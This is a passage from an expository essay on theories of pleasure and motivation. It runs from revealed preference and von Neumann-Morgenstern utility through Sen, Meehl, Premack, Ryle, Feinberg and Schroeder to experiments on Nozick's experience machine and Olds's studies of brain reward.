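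The first expression is a basket's cost at January prices, and the second is its cost at February prices. Anna has £100 in January, so no basket she can afford then has a utility above 100. Her 2 dinners and 6 films cost £100 at January prices and £140 at February prices, so their utility is 100, the highest she could reach. The same reasoning works for February. The square of this function would fit her purchases equally well.

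The claim that people maximise utility can be tested only if we assume that more is better, or make some other assumption that rules out indifference between all baskets. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, someone who is indifferent between all baskets maximises utility whatever they buy, so a constant utility function fits every possible set of purchases. Once we assume that more is better, Anna's first pair of purchases refutes the claim. Afriat also showed how to measure the size of such a failure. Anna's contradiction disappears if we allow that she may waste a fifth of her budget, since each rejected basket cost £80 out of her £100.

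But the test doesn't measure pleasure. Anna would pass if she disliked both dinners and films and bought them on a doctor's orders, as long as the orders were consistent. She could also fail while seeking only pleasure, for instance if she had grown tired of dinners by February. An economist could save the theory by saying that her preferences had changed, but if any failure can be explained that way, the claim is unfalsifiable again.

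### Numbers from gambles

Shopping reveals only an order, but choices between gambles can reveal more. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's choices between gambles fit a particular formula if they meet four conditions:

1. The person can rank any two gambles, counting ties.
2. The ranking never runs in a circle.
3. If the person ranks one gamble between two others, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
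4. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. If Anna prefers the visit to the concert, she also prefers a coin toss between the visit and a night at home to a coin toss between the concert and a night at home.

According to the theorem, such a person acts as if each outcome had a number and they were choosing the gamble with the highest average, weighting each number by the outcome's probability. Suppose Anna likes the visit best and the night at home least, and we give them the numbers 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between the concert for certain and a 70% chance of the visit, otherwise a night at home, the concert gets 0.7. We can now predict how she will choose between two new gambles. An even chance of the concert or a night at home is worth 0.35, and a 40% chance of the visit, otherwise a night at home, is worth 0.4. The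 theory predicts that she will take the second gamble, and it is wrong about her if she doesn't.

These numbers form a cardinal scale, though the zero and the unit are arbitrary. If we gave the night at home 10 and the visit 30, the concert would get 24, which is still seven-tenths of the way from 10 to 30.

The scale measures what chances Anna will accept, though it resembles Jevons's quantities. Someone who enjoys all three evenings as much as Anna does, but hates uncertainty, might give up a guaranteed concert only for a 90% chance of the visit, and the concert would then get a value of 0.9. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, therefore distinguish *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in choice, from the value of a pleasure. They prove a similar theorem for pleasure, using lengths of time instead of probabilities. Their approach is closer to Jevons's graph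 and to what psychologists call *experienced utility*, how good or bad an outcome feels while it lasts.

### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began with Edgeworth's claim that self-interest alone moves every agent. He thought that revealed preference had protected this claim by making it true by definition. If economists say that Anna's choices reveal her preferences, and that her preferences show what is in her interest, then she serves her own interest whether she is an egoist or an altruist. Macaulay had made the same complaint about James Mill. Sen questioned "the invariable pursuit of self-interest in each act" and did not want to argue over the word "rational".

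Sen separated two ways in which concern for others can affect a choice. In *sympathy*, another person's situation affects one's own welfare. Someone who feels sick on hearing about torture and acts to stop it is acting on sympathy. In *commitment*, a person chooses something even though they think another available option would be better for their own welfare. Someone who feels no worse for knowing about the torture, but thinks it wrong and is ready to act against it, has a commitment.

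On this account, Anna acts from sympathy if her friend's loneliness would have spoiled her evening at the concert. She acts from commitment if she knew she would have enjoyed the concert more and went to her friend anyway. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, finds two kinds of sympathy in Sen's essay, a feeling about someone's situation and a motive to do something about it. He notes that sympathy threatens the orthodox theory less than commitment does. An economist can make Anna's welfare depend partly on her friend's comfort and still assume that she maximises her own welfare, but can't assume this if she acts from commitment, because she may then choose something other than what is best for her.

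A hedonist can deny that commitment exists and say Anna made the visit because she expected to feel guilty otherwise. Her choice alone can't show whether that explanation is right. Commitment also doesn't have to make her choices inconsistent. If she always keeps her promises, some utility function may fit everything she does, but it would be a mistake to treat that function as a measure of her welfare.

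Sometimes, though, a principle makes choices look inconsistent. Sen later gave the example of a polite guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the last apple in a bowl of one. The guest prefers an apple to nothing in the first case and the reverse in the second. We can restore consistency by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options, but to know that this description is right, we need to know something about manners as well as what the guest takes.

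Sen proposed that one ranking can't describe a person's choices, welfare and moral judgements at once. People can also rank their rankings. A smoker may prefer a cigarette to going without, yet wish they preferred going without.

### Economics without psychology

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer later defended economics without psychology in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). They argued that standard economic theory makes claims about choices but not about the brain, so evidence about the brain can't refute it. They were answering economists who hoped that brain research would improve theories of choice.

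Bernheim (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, who shares many of their concerns but is more hopeful about brain research, sets out the reasoning with a simple model. Let *x* stand for conditions that economists usually record, such as prices and income, and let *w* stand for everything else that affects a decision. A person's choice *y* depends on both:

*y* = *f*(*x*, *w*).

A neuroscientist wants to know how *x* and *w* produce brain activity, and how that activity produces *y*. An economist who wants to know how a sales tax affects average spending can compare spending under different taxes without studying these steps. The economist needs to choose between two theories of the brain only if they predict different spending, and can then in principle test them with spending data.

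Bernheim notes that the weak point is the phrase "in principle". Economists often lack the data they need, and evidence about the brain might then help them choose between models. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Schipper objects instead that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because parts of the theory have content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

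Gul and Pesendorfer can answer the charge of circularity because they don't offer utility as a cause. Bernheim likewise says that economists invent utility functions to summarise patterns in behaviour. On this view, Anna's utility function isn't evidence of what went on in her head. Computer scientists face the same limit when they infer a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, from what a person or machine does.

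### The law of effect

Psychologists stopped using pleasure to explain behaviour for similar reasons, but they still wanted to find a cause. At the end of the nineteenth century, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by, for example, pulling a loop. The cats scratched and pushed until they happened to open the box, and over repeated trials they escaped faster. Thorndike explained this by the *law of effect*, which states that when an animal makes several responses to a situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and the connection changes more when the satisfaction or discomfort is greater.

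In *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, Postman (1947) traces the idea to the British philosophers Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain. Spencer thought that natural selection had made beneficial things pleasant and harmful things unpleasant. In his account, an animal moves about more or less at random until it does something that brings food. The pleasure then sends extra nervous energy through the channels just used, making them easier to use again. Troland's equation linking pleasure to the strengthening of brain connections belongs to the same tradition.

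Thorndike, however, defined satisfaction without mentioning feelings. By his definition, an animal does nothing to avoid a satisfying state of affairs and often acts "to attain and preserve" it, while it avoids and abandons an annoying one. Postman observed that a critic could easily reword this as "The animal does what it does because it does it". He thought the parody probably unfair but saw a real danger, because Thorndike and his colleagues had made no serious attempt to check that their rewards were satisfying independently of the learning experiments. They assumed that people found it satisfying to hear the word "Right" or to win a little money.

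Postman thought the law of effect could guide research if psychologists identified satisfaction with pleasure or relief from tension, provided they could detect it by something other than learning. Without these ideas, he thought, the law was only the truism that what follows a response somehow affects later responses.

The psychologist Ernest Hilgard defended Thorndike by arguing that his definition does supply independent evidence. We can watch whether a cat approaches a piece of fish and stays with it, and afterwards test whether the cat learns to pull a loop when rewarded with fish. But by then many psychologists preferred a simpler definition, in which a *reinforcer* is an event that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. Under that definition, the statement that reinforcers strengthen behaviour looks true whatever animals do.

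### Meehl's Martian

In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), the American psychologist Paul Meehl accepted the simpler definition of a reinforcer and argued that the law could still be false. He first rejected the other definitions. Defining reinforcers by reports of pleasure would leave out animals and motives that people can't put into words. Nobody had found a physical property that all rewards share, or an event in the nervous system that occurs with every reward.

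He then imagined a Martian who knows nothing of needs or pleasures and watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often. After many runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian lists what happens only after a right turn. The rat has twisted its body to the right, and is nearer to a green wall, to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus. It is in a knotty wooden box, where it finds a cup of sunflower seeds. By changing these one at a time with other rats, the Martian learns that only the seeds have much effect on which way the rats turn, and that the effect is strongest in rats that haven't eaten for some time.

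So far the Martian knows that seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. This is a factual discovery, since the green wall might have mattered instead, but it doesn't yet support an explanation of anything else.

Next, the Martian gives hungry rats seeds for pulling chains, pressing levers and rolling marbles, and each of these actions becomes more frequent too. The Martian concludes that seeds will strengthen any response a rat can learn. Meehl called such a reinforcer *trans-situational*. The Martian can now explain why a rat has learned to press a new lever by saying that seeds followed each press, because the evidence that seeds are reinforcing had already come from the maze. Meehl compared this to explaining why a door keeps closing by pointing to its spring, since we know what springs do from other springs.

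After testing water and other rewards in the same way, the Martian might generalise again and claim that every reinforcer is trans-situational. Meehl called this claim the *Weak Law of Effect*. A stimulus that strengthens one learnable response but not another would count against it. The *Strong Law of Effect* adds that all learning requires a trans-situational reinforcer. A single clear case of learning without one would refute the strong law.

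The law applies only to "learnable" responses. Meehl thought it would be almost impossible to train a very hungry cat to carry a piece of fresh liver across a room and put it down in exchange for food, because the cat would eat the liver. If psychologists could call a response unlearnable whenever a reinforcer failed to strengthen it, no failure would ever count against the law. Meehl avoided this by requiring separate evidence that the animal can learn the response, or that some stronger response, such as eating, gets in the way.

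Meehl's answer shows that an explanation can define its cause by an effect without being circular, if a psychologist identifies the cause in one situation and uses it to predict what will happen in another. Hedonists could do the same with a measure of pleasure, but the Martian's success does not support them, because the Martian predicts what rats will do without any idea of what seeds are like to eat.

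### Rewards that depend on the task

In *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws* (1959), the psychologist David Premack argued that there is no fixed list of reinforcers, contrary to Meehl's account. He proposed that one activity will reinforce another if and only if the animal does the first more often when both are freely available. He measured these rates before the experiment, so he could predict which activity would serve as a reward.

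Premack's first example was a single capuchin monkey. In 90-minute sessions with one device at a time, it operated a small hinged door about 100 times and pressed a lever about 50 times. Premack then locked the door so that the monkey had to press the lever before each use of it. Lever presses rose to about 120 a session. When he made the monkey use the door to unlock the lever, it used the door only about 80 times, so the lever did not reinforce using it. After he took the door away, the monkey still pressed the lever 78 times in the first session and 56 in the second, before its rate of pressing fell below the original level.

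One monkey isn't much evidence, and Premack offered it mainly to show the method. He also tested a first-grade class of 33 children with a pinball machine and a chocolate dispenser. In a free session, 61% of them played more often than they ate. A few days later, he required some of these children to eat a piece of chocolate before each turn at pinball, and they ate an average of 25.5 more pieces than before. Children with the same preference who could play freely, but had to play to get chocolate, ate only 5 more. Among the children who had eaten more than they played, those who had to play for their chocolate increased their turns at pinball by an average of 9.4, compared with 2 in their control group.

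The experimenter sometimes prompted a child who had done nothing for three minutes, for instance by wondering aloud what would happen if the child ate some candy. These prompts stopped once the child had done both activities in the required order, so they can't easily account for the whole difference. The result fits poorly with the idea that food is a reward and work is the means of getting it. Whether chocolate is a reinforcer depends on the child and on what the child has to do to get it.

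Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, cite further cases from Premack's later work. Running in a wheel can reinforce drinking in rats, and drinking can reinforce running, depending on which the rats do more at the time. This contradicts Meehl's Weak Law as he stated it, but it doesn't undermine his answer to the charge of circularity, because he had said all along that the law might turn out to be false.

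### What a schedule takes away

Premack usually allowed one use of the reward for each performance of the task. In 1974 William Timberlake and James Allison argued that this ratio mattered more than which activity was more frequent. They proposed that a task becomes more frequent when doing the usual amount of it would earn less than the usual amount of the reward. They called the shortage *response deprivation*.

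Let *i* be how much of the task someone does when both activities are free, and *c* how much of the reward activity. Let *I* be the amount of the task that a schedule requires in exchange for an amount *C* of the reward. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan give the condition for reinforcement, which in this notation is

*I*/*C* > *i*/*c*.

Suppose a girl usually spends 30 minutes of a free hour colouring and 10 minutes doing arithmetic, a ratio of 3 to 1. Her teacher then uses arithmetic as a reward for colouring.

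If five minutes of colouring earn one minute of arithmetic, the schedule's ratio is 5, above her usual ratio of 3. Her usual 30 minutes of colouring would earn only 6 minutes of arithmetic, 4 fewer than she would choose to do. Timberlake and Allison would predict that she colours more. Colouring for 40 minutes would earn her 8 minutes of arithmetic, and 50 would earn all 10. Premack's rule predicts no increase, because arithmetic is the less frequent activity.

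If instead two minutes of colouring earned one minute of arithmetic, her usual colouring would earn her 15 minutes. That is more arithmetic than she wants, so she would have no reason to colour more.

The rule also implies that a favourite activity can fail as a reward. If the teacher gives six minutes of colouring for each minute of arithmetic, the child's usual 10 minutes of arithmetic would earn her 60 minutes of colouring. That is twice what she would choose, so the offer shouldn't make her do more arithmetic.

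Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan report that Konarski and colleagues tested the surprising prediction with schoolchildren in 1980. The children coloured much more than they did arithmetic when both were freely available. When a schedule left them short of arithmetic, they coloured even more to get it. In 1985 the same group found that special-education students would do more writing to get access to arithmetic, or the reverse, depending on which one the schedule restricted.

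The rule also explains Premack's results with the monkey. The lever and door had free rates of 50 and 100, a ratio of 0.5. Requiring one lever press for each use of the door raises the ratio to 1, so lever pressing should increase. If the monkey must instead use the door to get access to the lever, the free ratio is 2 and the required ratio is still 1, so door use shouldn't increase. But if the monkey had to use the door three times for each lever press, Timberlake and Allison would expect door use to increase, and Premack would not.

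This rule is not circular, because researchers measure the free amounts before they impose the schedule. It can also be tested, since a shortage that produced no increase would be evidence against it. However, the free amounts hold only for the circumstances in which researchers measured them, and a child may want less arithmetic tomorrow. The inequality also gives the direction of the change but not its size.

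The rule also doesn't require different activities to be measured in the same unit. Premack had to compare activities with each other, and later insisted on measuring them all by the time they took. Timberlake and Allison compare colouring only with colouring and arithmetic only with arithmetic, so a teacher could count one in minutes and the other in problems solved. Researchers can predict which way the children's behaviour will change without knowing whether the children weighed the two activities on some inner scale of value, or by how much they enjoyed them.

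## Pleasure as aim, cause or by-product, from 1949

Timberlake and Allison could predict whether a child would colour more without asking whether the child enjoyed colouring. In the same decades, philosophers of action asked what it means to say that someone acts "for pleasure".

Pleasure may be a person's aim, as when Anna visits her friend to enjoy the company. It may instead be a cause of the action, as when the thought of her friend's relief pleases Anna and so moves her to go, although her aim is the relief. Or it may be a by-product, as when Anna goes because her friend is alone and comes home happy because the visit went well. The traditional hedonic account requires pleasure to be the aim.

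### Ryle and Anscombe on acting for pleasure

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure, John Locke and many of his successors seem to have thought of pleasure as a simple inner event that people can pick out from the rest of their experience. Such an event might drive action much as an itch drives scratching. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle rejected this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that a man who enjoys digging his garden digs with his whole attention and doesn't want to be doing anything else. His enjoyment is not a second experience that the digging produces.

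Ryle later contrasted enjoyment with sensations such as tickles. People can say where they feel a tickle, but it makes no sense to ask where in the body they feel their enjoyment of a concert. They can also like or dislike a tickle, so liking something can't just be another sensation.

Ryle also denied that naming a motive means naming an inner event that set off the action. We can explain why a glass broke by saying that a stone hit it, which is an event, or that it was brittle, which is a tendency to break. Ryle thought that vanity explains boasting in the same way that brittleness explains breaking.

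Ryle's account suits enjoying gardening better than relief from a headache, which people plainly feel. Hedonists can also reply that a feeling need not have a place in the body. Troland, for example, treated pleasantness as a dimension of experience as a whole. But Ryle's account creates a difficulty for anyone who explains actions by enjoyment. If enjoying digging partly consists of wanting to go on digging, then "he went on because he enjoyed it" means nearly the same as "he went on because he wanted to".

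The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), credited Ryle with making pleasure a puzzle again. She thought that if pleasure were an "internal impression", it would be superficial to make it the point of actions. A sensation such as a tingle just happens to a person, and we would still need to know why anyone should act to get one.

In her book *Intention* (1957), Anscombe described intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. If someone knocked a cup off a table because a face at the window made them jump, the face was only a cause. If Anna says she went because her friend was alone, she gives a reason, since she tells us what made going seem worthwhile to her.

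"For pleasure" sometimes gives a reason of this kind. It is a natural answer from someone swimming in the sea, and shows that the swimmer needs no further purpose, but it would be puzzling from someone paying a gas bill. Anscombe also imagined someone who wants a saucer of mud. If they said only that they would enjoy having it, we would ask what there was to enjoy. A series of "Why?" questions can also end without any mention of pleasure, for instance when someone says that an action is their duty.

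A hedonist can answer that people don't always know what moved them. The American philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not *because* of that reason. Anna had two reasons, her friend's loneliness and the pleasure of company. Her sincere answer is some evidence of which one moved her, but not proof.

### Satisfaction and wanting

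The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. He explained that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the old sow worrying about them. Butler would have replied that leaving them could upset Lincoln only if he already cared what happened to the pigs.

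Joel Feinberg attacked several arguments for egoism in his essay *Psychological Egoism*. One was that since people act on their own desires, they are all out for their own satisfaction. Feinberg replied that "satisfaction" can mean either that what a person wanted has happened or that the person feels pleased. The philosopher Bernard Williams later imagined a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party in a cathedral. If he arranged it in his will, he would get what he wanted without being alive to feel pleased.

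Feinberg also asked egoists who say that people want only satisfaction to explain what satisfaction is. If it is getting what one wants, and satisfaction is all anyone wants, then satisfaction is getting satisfaction, and we never learn what anyone is trying to get. This regress is a problem for people who define pleasure as the satisfaction of desire, but not for hedonists who think pleasure is a feeling that can come without any earlier desire, as in Sidgwick's example of pleasant smells.

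Egoists also point out that people usually feel pleased when they succeed. Feinberg, like Butler, denied that this makes pleasure their purpose. He borrowed William James's example of a steamship that burns coal all the way across the ocean, though burning coal isn't the purpose of the voyage.

Another argument is that, because parents use rewards and punishments to teach children to be kind, kindness must always be a means to reward. But parents may sometimes need rewards without kindness always depending on them. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2007 that children as young as 14 months spontaneously help someone who seems to need it. An egoist could still say that children are born expecting to benefit from helping, so this result doesn't settle what the children want.

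Feinberg's best-known objection is that egoists keep their theory true by changing what its words mean, as Macaulay had complained about "self-interest" and Sidgwick about "pleasure". The word "want" is just as easy to redefine. If every deliberate action counts as doing what one wants most, then a man who dreads the dentist but keeps his appointment is doing what he wants most, and we would need another word for how he feels about things he looks forward to, such as going to the beach.

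Thomas Nagel explained in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) why the claim about wanting is easy to defend. Some desires, such as hunger, come over people. Others, which Nagel called *motivated* desires, arise because a person has seen a reason to do something. For example, someone who finds the fridge empty decides to go shopping, and so wants to go shopping.

Suppose Anna goes because her friend is alone. We can say that she wanted to help, but our only grounds for saying so may be that she acted for that reason. The desire need not be something separate that made her act on it. "Everyone does what they want" then follows from the fact that people act for reasons, and we can't learn from it what those reasons are.

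Nagel's critics reply that a fact can't move anyone by itself. Another person might learn that the same friend was alone and go to the concert anyway, so Anna must already have cared about her friend. This is a serious defence of the role of desire, but it doesn't help hedonists, because the desire it attributes to Anna is concern for her friend rather than a desire for pleasure.

### Support from reinforcement and the brain

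The American philosopher Michael Slote thought in 1964 that psychology might give egoism better support. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner started with a few unlearned drives, including hunger, thirst and sex, and explained all other motives by reinforcement. A child might first learn to value approval because it comes with food, and then learn to help others because helping brings approval.

Slote considered a theory on which a learned motive never becomes independent of the drives behind it. On this theory, the desire to help would die out if helping never again led to any of the original rewards. He concluded that altruistic desires might all be instrumental, though he claimed only that there was "at least some reason to think" the theory might be true. He appears to have rejected egoism later, and psychologists no longer think that conditioning explains all learning.

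Even if the desire died out, that would not show what it had been a desire *for*. As in Troland's theory, pleasure could keep Anna's concern for her friends alive without being what she wants. Garson compares this to natural selection, with desires that go with pleasure surviving and others disappearing. On Garson's view, a desire can survive this way even if it is never fulfilled. For example, a monk may want sex all his life because he enjoys imagining it.

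Slote's argument also said little about pleasure, since hunger and thirst are not desires for pleasure. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo tried to fill this gap in 1990 with research on the brains of rats. Her argument was roughly this:

1. A single reward system in the brain is the source of motivation.
2. The events in that system are pleasures.
3. People want these events because they find them satisfying in themselves, and want everything else because of its connection with them.

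For Morillo, all other desires depend on the reward event. Anna may want money for a ticket and a ticket for the music, but this series of desires ends with the reward event. Morillo called the idea "highly speculative" and said it rested on "empirical straws in the wind".

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder attacked step 2 in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). By then the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues had shown in rats that the motivation to get a reward can vary independently of the pleasure in getting it. Schroeder concluded that the brain's reward centre can indirectly activate a pleasure centre but isn't one itself. Step 3 is also weak, because even if every desire depended on a pleasant event in the brain, people would not have to *want* that event, any more than the ship's captain has to want to burn coal.

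### Desire as reward, pleasure as a gauge

Schroeder's own theory reverses Morillo's order. The three faces in his title are desire's links to action, pleasure and reward. Many philosophers define a desire as a state that moves people to act, but Schroeder objected that intentions and habits do this too. Others define desire by its link to pleasure. He argued against them that people's pleasures fade more than their desires in mild depression, and that rewards often strengthen behaviour without any conscious feeling. This last argument assumes that pleasure is always conscious, which the recent blog essay *Pleasure and Desire* denies.

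Schroeder concluded that reward is what makes something a desire. Some of the brain's representations of the world feed a signal that changes how the brain will respond in future. Anna has an intrinsic desire for her friend's comfort if her representation of it feeds this signal in its own right, not just because she connects it with something else she wants. The desire will usually move her to act and bring her pleasure when it is satisfied, but it would still be a desire if it did neither.

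Pleasure, on this theory, is a kind of sense that registers when a person's desires are met more fully than the person expected. Suppose Anna expects the visit to meet her desires to degree 5. If it meets them to degree 8, she feels pleasure at a gain of 3, and if it meets them only to degree 2, she feels displeasure. The feeling can affect what she does next, as seeing rain can lead her to take an umbrella. But Schroeder thought it had no more power to drive action than sight has.

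The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubted that this covers all pleasures. If Anna expects degree 5 and gets it, the theory seems to imply that she feels no pleasure, yet people enjoy evenings that go just as they expected. The reviewer also thought the argument from depression fails to address hedonists' main concern, because it is about lasting preferences and they mainly want to explain what draws a person to act at a given moment. A depressed father may still love his children without feeling drawn to play with them today.

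Because hunger comes and goes, Schroeder also counted the desire for food as merely instrumental, a means to keeping blood sugar and other levels steady. As the reviewer pointed out, it is a stretch to say that steady levels are all a hungry child wants for its own sake when reaching for a roll. The philosopher Moritz Schlick had explained action by the pleasure people take *now* in a future prospect, a version of hedonism that Schroeder's criticisms largely did not address.

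Garson thinks that the brain research hasn't refuted even the view that people aim only at pleasure. Some patients with Parkinson's disease compulsively take more of their medication than they need, without greatly enjoying it. But he knew of no well-documented case of a person who strongly wanted something while expecting no pleasure from it. Separate brain mechanisms for wanting and pleasure make such a case possible in theory, but don't show that it occurs.

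Schroeder developed his theory with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), where addiction is an important case. Desire for an ordinary food normally settles at a level that matches what the food provides. But addictive drugs stimulate the brain's reward signal artificially, so desire for them can keep growing even when the addict gets little pleasure from them and expects little.

Arpaly and Schroeder observe that we think badly of a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine, but probably even worse of one who does it to watch football. This difference is hard to explain if the addict's desire for cocaine is as strong as it looks. They answer that habit and unusually intense cravings make the desire look stronger than it is. If so, what people do is an unreliable measure of how much they desire something. The book's reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical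 Reviews was unconvinced, because craving seems to be just what a strong, frustrated desire is like.

The same reviewer suggested that Arpaly and Schroeder were "in effect" proposing a kind of psychological egoism, since reward for the agent drives every action. Feinberg's point about satisfaction helps them answer this. The reward signal occurs in Anna's brain and the desire is her own, but the desire is for her friend's comfort. It is harder to answer the reviewer's other doubt, that people may be able to use self-control to act on a judgement about what is best even when the reward system favours something else. If so, one system doesn't supply all human motives.

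### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick separated pleasure from the things that usually bring it by imagining a machine that can give you any experience you like. He gave a fuller version in *The Examined Life* (1989). You can feel that you are writing a great poem, or loving someone who loves you back, while you are only connected to the machine. It never fails, you will forget having plugged in, and nobody needs you outside because everyone else can use a machine too. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for the rest of your life.

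If all anyone wants from writing a poem is the feeling of having written it, people should agree to enter Nozick's experience machine. Nozick expected most to refuse, and most do. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave the 1974 version to 79 students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. In *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), Hindriks and Douven used a shorter version, and 71% preferred reality.

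The philosopher Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people were refusing because they didn't want to give up the life they had. He reversed the question by asking students to imagine being told that they had been living in a machine all along and could now unplug. Some were told nothing about their real life, some that they were in a maximum security prison, and some that they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The results, as reported by The Chronicle of Higher Education, appear below beside what we would expect from people who cared about only one thing.

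| Real life outside the machine | Chose reality | Expected if only reality matters | Expected if only pleasure matters | Expected if only keeping one's present life matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not described | 54% | All | Depends on what people imagine | None |
| Prison | 13% | All | Almost none | None |
| Rich artist in Monaco | 50% | All | Most | None |

No single motive fits all three results. How pleasant the real life sounded clearly mattered, since far more people chose Monaco than prison. Yet half the participants turned down Monaco, and no more people chose it than chose a life they knew nothing about. In a further version, de Brigard told participants that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, and 59% chose to stay in the machine.

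De Brigard attributed these results to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. This weakens Nozick's argument. If people tend to keep whatever life they have, most would refuse the machine even if they placed no special value on reality.

Status quo bias is not a defence of the hedonic account of motives, however, since a person who turns down a more pleasant life simply because it is different is not choosing by expected pleasure. A hedonist could reply that the change itself would be distressing, but would need evidence of that distress other than the refusal. *Experience machine experiments* describes the philosopher Basil Smith's suggestion that people may instead be trying to keep their existing relationships, which could be rational.

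The experiment was also small. The 13% in the prison version was 3 of 24 people, and de Brigard didn't ask a comparison group Nozick's original question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives 13% as the result of the reversed test without mentioning the prison, which makes the effect look much larger than it was. De Brigard still defends his conclusion. In a 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, he adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk.

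### Later versions of the machine

Weijers tried to find out how much each distraction contributes. He invented a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Students were asked what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% who said they would plug themselves in when given Nozick's version.

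He reached this figure in three steps. Removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves added 12 points, and splitting the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality added another 12. On these figures, the status quo explains less than a third of the change. Weijers concluded that his improved case gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to how well a life goes.

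In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) noticed that Boris's machine life was much more enjoyable than his real one. People might value reality and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 participants said that Boris should choose reality. Participants could not answer that the lives were equally good, but only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

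Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, objects that such comparisons offer reality as a "freebie". Even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure is good for people should choose reality for Boris. If both lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality sacrifices no pleasure, and there is a 5% chance that it brings something else of value.

When Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences, the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so they could take it and still live among their real friends. Many people may therefore accept artificial pleasure if they don't have to give up everything else for it.

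### Motives and well-being

Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine against hedonism about *well-being*, the theory that only pleasure makes a life go better for the person living it. People can be wrong about what is good for them, so that theory could be true even if nobody wanted to plug in, and false even if pleasure were all that anyone wanted.

The same answer can therefore matter to the debate about motives but not to the one about well-being. Some of Weijers's participants refused because they had responsibilities to others, and a philosopher in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Nozick told people to set such concerns aside, so these people misread the question about well-being, but their answers are directly relevant to the debate about motives because they report a concern for someone else. About a third of the people who refused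 in Weijers's study ignored some other part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down, and their answers are of little use in either debate.

Judgements about Boris have the opposite limitation, because they show what people think is good for him, not what they want for themselves. The same is true of the more realistic experiment in *Red or Blue Pill?* (Arrieta and Bolte, 2023), in which people make decisions for another participant who may be mistaken about whether he has got what he wanted. *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, by Arrieta Zefferino, reports a study of this type in which 42% of participants treated welfare as independent of a person's beliefs, 22% treated it as depending only on beliefs, and 29% cared about both. To draw conclusions about people's own motives, we would have to assume, as Arrieta and Bolte do, that people choose for others as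 they would for themselves.

Refusing the machine is evidence against the claim that people always aim at the most pleasant future, but much weaker evidence against the claim that pleasure causes their choices. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to live in the real world. Someone might also refuse because they find the thought of a fake life unpleasant now, even if they are sure they would be happier in the machine.

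All of these experiments also rely on what people say they would choose. Smith objected that filling in a questionnaire is different from really facing the machine. Being calm and detached may help people judge what makes a life good, but it seriously weakens a test of what would motivate them.

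## Brain reward, trade-offs, wanting and liking, from 1954

People lose nothing by refusing an imaginary machine, but in laboratory experiments, people and animals experience what they choose, and researchers can change how good or bad it feels.

In the early 1950s the American psychologist James Olds, then at McGill University in Montreal, put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field. He used a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current through the electrode. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had last received the current.

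Olds and his colleague Peter Milner tested whether rats would work for electrical stimulation of the brain. Their 1954 paper, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that the stimulation acted as a reinforcer. Becker, Bräscher and colleagues (2019), in *The role of hedonics in the Human Affectome*, recount later experiments in which rats pressed a lever for hours until they were exhausted. Some gave up their only chance to eat that day.

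The rats worked to turn on the current even though it ended no need that anyone could identify. This did not fit the explanation many psychologists had given, that reward is the removal of a need or discomfort, as when food ends a rat's hunger. In an early survey of 76 points in the rat brain, rats came back for more stimulation at 36 points and avoided it at 11. Olds later wrote that many researchers regarded the rewarding regions as the brain's counterparts of the good things in life. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the 1954 paper with having "brought pleasure into the brain".

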